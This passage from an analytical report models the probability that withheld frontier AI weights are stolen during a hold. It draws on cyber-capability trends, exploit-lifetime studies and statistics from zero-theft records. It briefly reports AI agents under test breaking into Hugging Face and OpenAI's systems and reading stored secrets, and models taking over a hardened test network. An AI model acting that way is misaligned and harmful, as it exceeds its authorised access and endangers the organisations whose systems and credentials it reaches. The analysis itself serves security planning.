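It is doubtful that the effect would continue through a hold of several years. Anyone can obtain and study mass-market software, but an attacker can't buy a copy of a developer's private storage system, so familiarity might grow very slowly. The developer can also change the system. Clark and colleagues propose giving old software a second honeymoon through automated diversity, which varies the software so that knowledge of one version is less useful against another. Learning from failed attempts on the developer's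 own system is a separate process.

### Attack tools that improve with the calendar

Better tools may make the developer's systems easier to break into even if nobody studies those systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures progress by the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete without help. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

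In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks took eight hours or more, and the new models completed nearly all of those, so few tasks were left that were hard enough to measure the models' limits.

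A separate study by Lyptus Research also found growth, but at a slower rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

More recent models have passed a harder test. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model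 released in 2026 would succeed.

If AI can shorten the steps of a real operation this much, the quiet early months in the three-step example could shrink to days. But the test network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

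**Time from disclosure to exploitation.** Another measure of attackers' speed is how soon they exploit a flaw after it becomes public. Shaffer and Voicu used a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and compared the date each flaw appeared in the national vulnerability database with the date it entered the catalogue. About 16% of the flaws entered the catalogue on or before the day they appeared in the database. The share exploited by that day may be higher, because attackers may use a flaw for some time before the government lists it.

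Shaffer and Voicu fitted a Weibull curve to the other 1,362 flaws and found a k of about 0.6, which means that the hazard from a single flaw falls with age. They describe a rising hazard as unlikely for exploitation. However, they measure time from when a flaw becomes public, while a developer measures it from the start of the hold, and new flaws keep appearing. If flaws of this kind become public at a steady rate and the developer patches none of them, the total hazard is proportional to T^0.6. It is about 2.3 times as high after four years as after one, even though each flaw becomes less dangerous. With prompt patching, the total could stay flat.

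These figures are not theft hazards, because a doubling of task length has no fixed effect on how often attackers try or how likely each attempt is to succeed. If one step requires a bribed employee or physical access to an offline vault, AI could become much better at hacking without changing the chance of success. If the only obstacle is a task slightly too hard for the models, one improvement could raise the chance from almost nothing to near certainty, as in the Zero Energy test.

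*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows how uneven the effect can be. The success rate on attacks against real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. These results don't give an analyst a single multiplier to apply to a hazard rate, and a well-defended vault might be most like the challenges that both models failed.

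The figures on exploitation times cover only publicly known flaws, mostly in common products, while a capable state might use flaws that nobody has disclosed. Even for known flaws, the added risk from faster exploitation depends on how quickly the developer patches. A developer that always patches within three days faces little extra risk if attackers' typical delay falls from 30 days to 10, but a fall to one day would leave it exposed.

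An analyst can still use a Gompertz curve to see what a given growth rate would imply. If the hazard is 0.5% a month at the start of the hold, or 0.06 per year, and doubles every year, the cumulative hazard is 0.0866 after one year, 0.606 after three and 2.68 after five. The third row below shows the resulting theft probabilities. The other rows use the same starting hazard with different doubling times.

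| Doubling time of the hazard | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 5.8% | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Three years | 6.5% | 22.9% | 43.2% |
| One year | 8.3% | 45.4% | 93.2% |
| 4.7 months | 15.2% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row shows what would happen if the theft hazard grew as fast as the task lengths in AISI's February estimate. There is no evidence that it does, but the table shows that over a long hold, the growth rate can matter more than the starting hazard. Estimates of the starting hazard may also go out of date quickly. Engadget reports that the NCSC advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

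**AI-assisted defence.** The case against a rising hazard is that defenders have AI too. A developer in a hold can use its best models to search its own systems for flaws and fix them before an attacker uses them. Those models may include the withheld one, which attackers do not have unless they have already stolen it. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Shaffer and Voicu cite AI-assisted discovery as one of the main reasons published flaws are forecast to rise from about 48,000 in 2025 to more than 65,000 in 2026.

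In a Gompertz model, the hazard's growth rate is the rate at which better attack tools raise it minus the rate at which better defences lower it. If attack tools alone would double the hazard every year and defences alone would halve it every 18 months, the hazard would double every three years. The five-year theft probability would then be 43.2%, compared with 93.2% without the better defences. If defences alone would halve the hazard every year, it would stay constant.

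This argument is stronger for a leading AI developer than for an ordinary company, but it is probably strongest early in a hold. AISI explains that the gap between the best closed models and freely available ones gives defenders time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts that gap at about four months, much less than a multi-year hold. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, which a developer may struggle to do on an isolated system where every change needs careful checks first.

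### Jumps when a new exploit appears

Attack methods can also improve all at once. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (Liu, Soska and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper to Liu and colleagues' work on hacked websites, gives several examples. It tracks the hazard for sites running particular versions of WordPress, a common program for managing websites. In early 2013 attackers compromised a few sites running version 3.5.1, apparently as a test. Little happened for several weeks, and the estimated hazard fell back to zero just before a much larger campaign began.

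A developer that saw only the quiet weeks could have thought the danger was over, although attackers already had a working method. Attackers hit another version, 3.2.1, in late 2011 and then mostly ignored it. The hazard for several versions changed together in the summer of 2011, and Liu and colleagues suggest that such versions may share a flaw or an add-on. Developers that store their models on the same software could also see their hazard jump at the same time.

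How much a jump in the hazard raises the theft probability depends on the jump's height and how long it lasts. Suppose a new exploit raises the hazard by 0.20 per month for half a month, until the developer installs a patch. The exploit adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard, the same amount as 20 months at a background rate of 0.005 per month. If the developer installs the patch within two days, the exploit adds only about 0.013.

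Whether jumps make the hazard rise over the hold depends on whether the developer can close the exploits that cause them. If exploits appear at random and the developer closes each one, the hazard spikes, but its expected level is about the same in the fifth year as in the second. With an average of one jump of this size every two years, each lasting half a month, the five-year theft probability would be 41.6%, compared with 25.9% from the background rate alone. If the developer can't close the exploits, perhaps because the flaw is in the hardware, each jump raises the hazard for the rest of the hold, and the expected level climbs.

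WordPress sites may be a misleading guide to the size of these jumps. Many sites run the same version, so attackers can compromise them in large batches with one exploit. A developer's vault is a single target, and an exploit may help with only one step of the route to the weights. In the earlier four-step example, an exploit that guarantees access to the weights raises the chance of that step succeeding from 20% to 100%, and the chance of a complete theft from 2% to 10% per attempt. At 5 attempts a year, the hazard jumps from 0.10 to 0.50 per year, which is a serious increase but far short of certain theft. The increase is limited in this way only if the same exploit does not defeat several layers of defense.

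## Falling hazard

The hazard can also fall during a hold, because the developer protects the weights better or thieves lose interest in them. A long hold looks much safer under a falling hazard than under a constant one, so it matters whether the decline is real. The best statistics on the subject describe individual software flaws, but a system's hazard can stay level while the hazard from each flaw falls.

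### What makes the risk decline

Security work is the most direct cause of a falling hazard. A developer may begin a hold with unreviewed accounts and poorly separated networks, then spend months fixing them. Later fixes tend to reduce the hazard less, because a sensible team fixes the worst weaknesses first. The gains can also reverse. Shaffer and Voicu note that safeguards lose effectiveness as maintenance slips and attackers change their techniques, although their model doesn't yet include this.

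Reducing the number of copies, or of people with access, lowers only the part of the hazard that depends on them. Insiders accounted for 0.02 of the 0.10 annual rate divided earlier among three kinds of attacker. If that 0.02 came equally from 50 people and the developer limits access to 10 of them, the insider rate falls to 0.004 and the total to 0.084. The five-year theft probability drops from 39.3% to 34.3%. The hazard would fall further if outside attackers also rely on stolen staff accounts, and less if the ten who keep access are the people a thief would have approached anyway.

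The weights also become less attractive once rivals catch up. Few thieves would pay for an expensive operation to steal a model when they can download one that is just as good. Freely available models are about four months behind the best closed ones on cyber tests, so this could happen in the first year of the holding period.

Whether the hazard falls depends on who else is holding back. If one developer pauses and the others continue, its weights soon become outdated. If all the leading developers pause together, the held models may remain the best in existence for years, and the hazard could rise because theft becomes one of the few ways left to get ahead. If weights do lose value, stealing them also does less harm, which the theft probability does not measure.

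### A one-time drop and a gradual decline

Moving the weights to offline storage lowers the hazard once, on the day of the move. For illustration, let the chance of theft be 2% a month on networked systems and 0.2% a month offline, and let the developer make the move at the start of month 6 of a three-year hold:

1. The weights survive months 1 to 5 with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the theft probability by then is 9.6%.
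2. If they do, they survive months 6 to 36 with probability 0.998³¹, or 94.0%.
3. The survival probability for the whole hold is 0.904 × 0.940, or 85.0%, and the theft probability is 15.0%.

Without the move, the three-year probability of theft would be 51.7%, so the move helps a great deal. But it can't reduce the 9.6% chance of theft in the first five months, so the total would be 9.6% even if the new vault were perfect. If the developer had moved the weights on the first day, the three-year probability would have been 7.0%, so the five-month delay more than doubles the risk.

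Moving the weights can also be dangerous, because someone has to copy them to new hardware and then find and erase every old copy. If the move adds a one-off 5% chance of theft, the three-year total rises to 19.3%.

A gradual decline works differently. The table compares four hazards with the same theft probability in the first year.

| Hazard | One year | Three years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
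| Constant | 9.5% | 25.9% | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9.5% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 32.8% |
| Halving every year | 9.5% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Constant for one year, then 90% lower | 9.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 17.3% |

If the hazard halves every year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.2, so the theft probability never exceeds 18.1%, however long the hold lasts. The cumulative hazard has no such limit under the Weibull model, where the hazard falls more and more slowly, or under the one-time drop, so in both cases the theft probability approaches 100%. The one-time drop gives the lowest risk in the table at ten years, but after about eleven years it is riskier than the hazard that halves. Knowing that the hazard is falling is therefore little help in judging the risk of a long hold without an estimate of how fast it falls and whether it levels off.

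A Weibull curve with k below 1 also puts much of the risk at the beginning. With a k of 0.6, half of the first year's cumulative hazard comes in the first 3.8 months, and the hazard rate grows without limit as time approaches zero. That shape may suit a newly published flaw that attackers are racing to use, but it is harder to see why the first hours of a hold would be so dangerous.

### What offline storage costs

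Storing the weights offline prevents theft over a network. Dishonest staff, burglars and infected devices brought into the building can still lead to theft, so the remaining hazard could be well above 0.2% a month at a site with weak physical security.

How much a developer gives up by isolating the weights depends on why it is holding the model back. If it only wants to keep the model out of circulation until a certain date, it can leave the weights on a disk in a vault. If it is holding the model back for safety research, researchers have to run the model, perhaps many thousands of times, and some need to examine its internal calculations as well as its answers, which they can't do while the weights are in a vault. Isolation also prevents the developer from using the model to search its own systems for flaws.

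As a compromise, the developer can put processors in the isolated facility, let researchers work there and allow only their results to leave. The developer must then pay for a dedicated computing cluster, and the researchers lose many of their usual online tools. Everyone who enters adds to the insider hazard, and any channel that carries results out could also carry part of the weights.

Isolation that slows the research can cancel much of its own benefit by lengthening the holding period. Suppose the hold ends when the research does. If the work takes 12 months on networked systems with a 2% monthly chance of theft, the total probability of theft is 21.5%. If isolation cuts the monthly chance to 0.5% but makes the work take three times as long, the probability over 36 months is 16.5%. Isolation then reduces the monthly risk by three-quarters but the total risk by less than a quarter.

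Another option is to take the weights out of storage only for limited sessions. At the earlier rates, a model online for a quarter of the time has a three-year theft probability of 21.0%, compared with 7.0% if always offline and 51.7% if always online. This estimate applies the online rate only during sessions. An attacker who gets into the research systems during one session could wait for the next, so the true figure might be higher.

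### Deleting the weights

Deletion is the limiting case, in which the hazard falls to zero and the theft probability stops rising. In the example above, the probability stays at 9.6% if the developer deletes every copy at the end of month 5.

"Every copy" includes backups, fine-tuned versions and snapshots saved during training. It would also be hard to prove to a government or a rival developer that no copy is left. Deleting the weights leaves the training code and data, which could help a thief build a similar model, although that would not count as theft of the weights.

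The developer can't study a deleted model, and replacing it would mean paying for another training run. If someone had already stolen a copy unnoticed, deletion would leave the thief with the only one, and the developer could no longer use the model to work out what the thief can do with it. This is a good argument for keeping one well-protected offline copy, at least while an undetected theft remains plausible. Deletion is easiest to justify once a better model has replaced the old one, but by then thieves are probably less interested in the old model.

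### The falling hazard of a single flaw

Shaffer and Voicu's Weibull fit to the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is some of the most direct evidence that a security hazard can fall with time. They estimated the shape parameter k at 0.605 from 1,362 flaws. When they added the 131 flaws that entered the catalogue on the day of publication, shifting them by one day, k fell to 0.514. They recommend testing values of k from 0.5 to 0.7.

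The table gives the hazard from a flaw as a percentage of its level one day after publication.

| Weibull shape k | Day 1 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.605 | 100% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 25.9% | 17.0% |

For example, suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of being exploited in its first 30 days. If k is 0.605 and nobody has exploited the flaw after a year, its chance of being exploited in the next 30 days is 2.3%. Under a constant hazard, it would still be 10%.

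Shaffer and Voicu caution that the government may list a flaw late, so the recorded delays are upper limits. The catalogue also reflects the US government's priorities and isn't a random sample of exploited flaws. They think both problems make their estimate of k too high, which would mean the true decline is even steeper. This is easy to see for the late listings but less obvious for the government's choice of flaws.

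The sample also contains only flaws that attackers did exploit, so the fit describes when those flaws are exploited, not how likely a flaw is to be exploited at all. Shaffer and Voicu take that likelihood from a separate scoring system. Part of the decline in hazard may only reflect attackers using the easy flaws early and leaving the hard ones.

Older evidence also suggests a falling hazard. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that the number of recorded exploits of a flaw grows roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure. This implies that the rate of new exploits falls like a Weibull hazard with a k of 0.5, the bottom of Shaffer and Voicu's range. Browne and colleagues counted repeated exploits as well as first ones, so the two results measure different things.

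### New flaws in an old system

The k of about 0.6 describes how the hazard changes with the age of a flaw, so applying it to the weights themselves would be a mistake. Weights held for three years may depend on software with a flaw that became public yesterday. Using this k for the weights would lower the five-year theft probability in the earlier comparison from 39.3% to 23.1%.

A small example shows the difference. One new flaw appears in the storage system at the start of every month, and the developer patches nothing. Each flaw adds 0.010 to the cumulative hazard in its first month, 0.005 in its second, 0.0025 in its third, and continues to halve its contribution every month.

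| Month of the hold | Hazard from the first flaw | Hazard from all later flaws | Total for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0150 | 0.0175 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.0194 | 0.0197 |
| 12 | Under 0.0001 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

Every flaw becomes less dangerous from the moment it appears, yet the system's hazard doubles to 0.020 a month and stays there. Over three years, the probability of theft would be 2.0% from the first flaw alone, compared with 50.3% from all the flaws together.

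If the developer patched every flaw at the end of its first month, the system's hazard would stay at 0.010 a month and the three-year probability of theft would be 30.2%. Few organisations are that fast. Shaffer and Voicu cite industry figures showing that organisations have historically fixed between 6.6% and 27.1% of their open flaws each month. In the example, fixing flaws at random would bring the hazard to about 0.0188 a month at the lower rate and 0.0157 at the higher. Half of the danger from each flaw comes in its first month, so patching four times as fast reduces the hazard by only 16%, and fixing the newest flaws first would reduce it more.

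Shaffer and Voicu's own model avoids the mistake by calculating the hazard from each flaw according to that flaw's age, then adding the results. In their illustration, an organisation's total hazard is lower than under a constant rate because most of its flaws are no longer new, but this alone doesn't make the hazard fall from one year to the next.

### Whether patching uses up the supply of flaws

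The system's hazard would fall if new flaws turned up less and less often. Software contains a limited number of flaws, so finding and fixing them should eventually leave fewer for attackers. Researchers disagree about whether this happens fast enough to notice.

Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which flaws were reported for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no statistically significant trend in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them and found a clear decline only for those from 1999. When he combined all the data without correcting for a bias that exaggerates depletion, the time needed to find half of the flaws was still roughly 2.5 to 3.5 years. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

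Rescorla did not detect a decline in the rate, but this does not show that the rate is constant. The FreeBSD sample contained 39 flaws and the Red Hat sample 51, so a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed. Rescorla also had to infer each flaw's age from a database that often listed the affected versions incompletely.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, dated flaws more carefully by tracing them through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Over 7.5 years, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which had been in the code since the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models tried fitted acceptably. Under that model, the reporting rate for old flaws fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, or from about one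 every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws by the end.

Depletion does seem to happen, but slowly. By this estimate, about a third of the old flaws remained after 7.5 years. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, estimated a faster decline, but he later added a note saying that the larger data set showed depletion starting later and proceeding more slowly.

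Later studies had mixed results. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both programs became more secure over time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found no evidence that the rate of security fixes was falling in Mozilla's software or in two Apache server programs. Neuhaus and Plattner attributed an apparent 93% drop in Mozilla's fixes to developers moving their work to a different code archive.

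Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Ozment and Schechter followed the flaws in a fixed body of old code. Neuhaus and Plattner counted fixes in programs whose developers kept adding code, which can introduce new flaws as fast as old ones are fixed. An AI developer can use this distinction during a hold by installing security patches but adding no new features to its storage system. If it also stops patching, publicly known flaws accumulate and it loses the benefit of depletion.

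More fundamentally, none of these counts measures search effort. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that reports of flaws do not record the number, skill or working time of the people searching, and Rescorla could not control for effort either. A falling count may mean that few flaws are left, or that researchers have moved on to newer software, which thieves who want a particular model have no reason to do.

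The same ambiguity affects the recent surge in published flaws, which Shaffer and Voicu put at 164% over the five years to 2025. We can't tell from the number of published flaws alone whether AI-assisted searching is using up the supply faster or reaching flaws that nobody could find before.

Even if Ozment and Schechter are right, the benefit over a typical holding period would be modest. Suppose the theft hazard starts at 0.10 per year and falls at the same average pace as OpenBSD's old flaws, halving about every 6.9 years. The five-year theft probability is 32.5%, compared with 39.3% for a constant hazard. For the hazard to fall much faster, the developer would have to change the system or its exposure instead of waiting for its flaws to run out.

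### How long secret exploits last

Counts of reported flaws leave out those that attackers keep secret. RAND obtained rare access to records covering 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public fix when researchers found them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses these records to estimate how long such exploits last before the underlying flaw becomes public.

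The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after initial discovery. About a quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5. No characteristic of a flaw reliably indicated whether it would last a long or short time.

These lifetimes are close to what a constant rate of loss would produce. An exponential distribution with an average of 6.9 years would put the same two points at 2.0 and 9.6 years, so the real exploits had slightly more early losses. Under that distribution, an exploit has a 48% chance of still being secret after five years. An attacker who starts with three exploits with independent lifetimes has an 86% chance of keeping at least one through a five-year hold without finding any new ones.

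The attacker can also replace lost exploits. Once researchers had found a suitable flaw, they needed a median of only 22 days to turn it into a working exploit.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that, after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. Rescorla's account would predict such a small overlap if the supply of flaws is very large, because two groups searching separately would rarely find the same one. The small overlap also means that a developer can install every public patch promptly and still leave most of a capable attacker's private stockpile intact.

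Many of the exploits came from one group of researchers, called BUSBY in the study, and another group's exploits might have lasted longer or shorter. The records end in 2016, well before AI systems could search for flaws on a large scale. If defenders' use of AI doubled the rate at which secret exploits become public, the chance of an exploit lasting five years would fall from 48% to 23%, though the same tools could also help attackers find replacements.

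A surviving exploit adds to the theft hazard only if it works on software along a route to the weights. By moving the weights offline, a developer can make an attacker's exploits for internet-facing software useless without knowing which exploits the attacker has. Exploits that work through removable drives or maintenance equipment could still be a threat.

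## Uncertainty about the rate and the evidence of no known theft

A hold can look safer over time even if its protection hasn't improved and no attacker has lost interest. If the developer doesn't know the hazard rate, each month without a known theft is evidence that the rate is low. This evidence is stronger when a theft would be more likely to be discovered.

### A mixture of two rates

Suppose a developer believes its weights face a constant hazard rate of either 0.01 or 0.10 per month, depending on whether its storage system has a serious flaw that nobody has checked for. It considers the two rates equally likely. Over 36 months, the survival probability is exp(−0.36), or 69.8%, at the lower rate and exp(−3.6), or 2.7%, at the higher one. The average of the two is 36.2%, so the theft probability is 63.8%.

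The correct method is to calculate the theft probability at each rate and then average the results. Averaging the rates first gives 0.055 per month, which compounds over 36 months to a theft probability of 86.2%, 22 percentage points too high. If the flaw exists, theft is already close to certain, so most of the extra hazard adds little to the probability. Averaging the rates spreads that extra hazard over the cases in which the storage system is sound, where it raises the probability much more.

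The table follows the same mixture over a longer hold. The last two columns assume that no theft has happened by the time shown.

| Time | Theft probability, mixture | Theft probability, average rate compounded | Chance that the rate is 0.10 | Expected hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0.055 |
| 12 months | 40.6% | 48.3% | 25.4% | 0.033 |
| 24 months | 56.1% | 73.3% | 10.3% | 0.019 |
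| 36 months | 63.8% | 86.2% | 3.8% | 0.013 |
| 60 months | 72.4% | 96.3% | 0.4% | 0.010 |

After 12 months without a theft, the expected hazard falls from 0.055 to 0.033 per month, even though no hold's actual hazard has changed. Of 1,000 such holds, half at the low rate and half at the high rate, about 443 low-rate holds and 151 high-rate holds would still be intact after a year. The average hazard among the survivors is lower because high-rate holds now make up only about a quarter of them.

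This fall in the expected hazard comes from the developer learning which rate it probably faces. A developer could easily credit its security team instead, but real hardening lowers the rate itself. The two kinds of fall also respond differently to new events. If attackers acquire a much better tool in the second year, the quiet first year provides little evidence about the hazard from then on.

### Frailty and the general rule

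The idea comes from the study of human death rates. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity in Individual Frailty on the Dynamics of Mortality* (1979), the demographers Vaupel, Manton and Stallard gave each person a fixed "frailty", a number that multiplies the person's risk of death at every age. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors become more robust on average, and the population's death rate rises more slowly than any one person's risk.

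Compounding an average hazard rate overstates the probability of theft whenever the true rate is fixed but uncertain. As the rate h rises, the survival probability exp(−hT) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. On a curve of that shape, the average of the heights at any two points is above the height at their midpoint. The average survival probability is therefore higher than the survival probability at the average rate.

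The rule applies only if the uncertainty persists through the holding period. If the hazard were redrawn every month, with equal chances of being 0.01 or 0.10, the 36-month theft probability would be 85.7%, almost the same as the result of compounding the average hazard.

For frailties that follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard's approach gives a simple formula. If m is the average hazard rate and v is the variance of frailty around an average of 1, then

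survival probability = (1 + v × m × T)^(−1/v)

expected hazard at time T = m / (1 + v × m × T)

With m at 0.10 per year and v at 1, the theft probability is 33.3% over five years and 50.0% over ten. If the rate were known to be 0.10 per year, the probabilities would be 39.3% and 63.2%. Although every hold in the mixture has a constant hazard, the formula describes a Pareto distribution, the shape that fitted Holm's first intrusions.

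Frailty can also hide a rising hazard. If v is 1 and the observed hazard across a large group of holds stays flat at 0.10 per year, each hold's own hazard must be growing by about 10.5% a year, because the loss of the riskiest holds exactly offsets the growth. A flat observed hazard across many developers would therefore give any one of them little assurance that its own hazard isn't rising.

Developers' risks are linked if they depend on the same unknown. Suppose three developers each face the mixture above for one year. If each has its own storage system, and one may have the flaw while another doesn't, the chance of at least one theft is 79.0%. If all three use the same system, the chance is 63.8%, the same as for one developer over three years. Sharing a system lowers the chance of at least one theft but raises the chance that all three developers lose their weights.

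Waiting is a poor way to learn the rate because the developer bears the risk of theft in the meantime. A test attack can be faster. If testers would succeed in 80% of attacks when the flaw exists and 20% when it doesn't, a single failed attack lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 20%, a slightly larger drop than a year without theft produces. These percentages are invented, and a real test would be less informative if the testers were much weaker than the attackers the developer fears.

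### Thefts, leaks and near misses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. Several incidents in 2026 came close in some way, but none reported by 10 November was a confirmed theft of a frontier model's complete weights.

Whether the two older leaks cited by RAND count as thefts depends on the definition. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and in March 2023 a copy appeared online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that someone at a customer with early access had leaked one of the company's models. Both leaks are thefts in the broad sense, because a usable copy spread without the developer's permission. Neither is evidence about theft during a hold, because each developer had already given copies to outsiders.

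An analyst estimating the hazard of a hold should therefore leave out both the leaks and the time those models spent with outside recipients. The leaks are relevant if a developer plans to share a held model with external safety testers, because they show that a model can leak from a recipient even when the developer's own systems are secure.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets. Credentials are not weights, but an intruder, human or otherwise, would need them for the next step towards the weights.

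In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of intercepting conversations (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room around 28 September, and OpenAI says its security team found it two days later. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights (The Western Journal, *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*). The charge has not been proven, and OpenAI made its statement while the investigation was still under way.

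Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses and does not develop frontier models of its own, suffered two breaches in October 2026. The first affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). An incomplete model is not a usable copy. In the second breach, the attackers compromised an outside cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. In the same way, a developer that keeps a backup with a supplier is exposed to break-ins at the supplier and at the supplier's own suppliers.

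Governments may not know much more. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in autumn 2026 to ask for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally. Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, says that few cases of weight theft are known, while OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training their own models on the answers of American ones. Such imitation doesn't count as theft here.

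Complete answers to Khanna's letters would help an analyst more than the absence of confirmed thefts does. Fifty failed attempts and no attempts both leave a record with no thefts, but they support very different estimates of the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Estimating a rate from zero thefts

A short record without a theft would be unsurprising even if the risk were substantial. Dividing the number of thefts by the years of exposure gives a rate of zero, which is therefore not a credible estimate. Statisticians instead calculate the highest rate at which such a record would still be plausible.

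Exposure here means developer-years, where one developer guarding frontier weights for one year contributes one. If the yearly hazard rate is λ and the record covers n developer-years, the chance of no theft is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

1. exp(−λn) = 0.05
2. λn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996
3. λ is therefore about 3/n.

When no thefts have been recorded, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the annual theft rate at about three divided by the number of developer-years observed. For example, if the record covered five developers over three years, or 15 developer-years, the upper bound would be 0.20 per year. At that rate, the probability of theft would be 18.1% over one year and 63.2% over five. A record of this size with no thefts is therefore compatible with a probability of theft over five years that is anywhere from near zero to more than half.

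The bound means that if the rate were above 0.20, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.20, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before seeing the record.

Lowering the bound to 0.01 per year would take about 300 developer-years without a theft, or 30 years with ten developers. The bound is also sensitive to a single event. It would be 0.32 per year with one theft in 15 developer-years, and 0.42 with two. An analyst who counted the LLaMA and Mistral leaks without adjusting the exposure would get the second figure.

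The calculation also treats all developer-years as alike. If attackers' interest and tools have doubled the hazard every year, the absence of known thefts in 2024 is much weaker evidence about the current hazard than their absence in 2026. Five developers over three years then provide the equivalent of only 5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 8.75, developer-years at today's hazard, and the upper bound on today's rate rises to 0.34.

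Averaging across developers has a similar problem, since a developer with unusually weak security could face a rate well above the group's bound. The record also mostly covers models in everyday use, so it may overstate the risk to weights moved to an offline vault.

### Thefts that nobody has noticed

The calculation so far assumes that every theft would be known by now. If only half would be, 15 developer-years provide as much evidence as 7.5 fully observed ones, and the upper bound doubles to 0.40 per year.

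A single fraction is a simplification, because older thefts have had more time to surface. If thefts take three years on average to become public, one from early 2024 would probably be known by the end of 2026, but one from last month almost certainly would not. The next table applies different assumptions to the same five developers over three years. For the delays, it assumes a hidden theft has the same chance of coming to light every month.

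| Assumption about discovery | Equivalent years of full observation | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate | Five-year theft probability at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thefts become public at once | 15.0 | 0.20 | 63.2% |
| Average delay of one year | 10.2 | 0.29 | 76.8% |
| Half are public by now | 7.5 | 0.40 | 86.4% |
| Average delay of three years | 5.5 | 0.54 | 93.4% |
| One in ten is public by now | 1.5 | 2.00 | Over 99.9% |

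The bound of 2.00 per year at the bottom of the table is high because detection there is so poor that the record rules out almost nothing. It is not a realistic estimate of the hazard.

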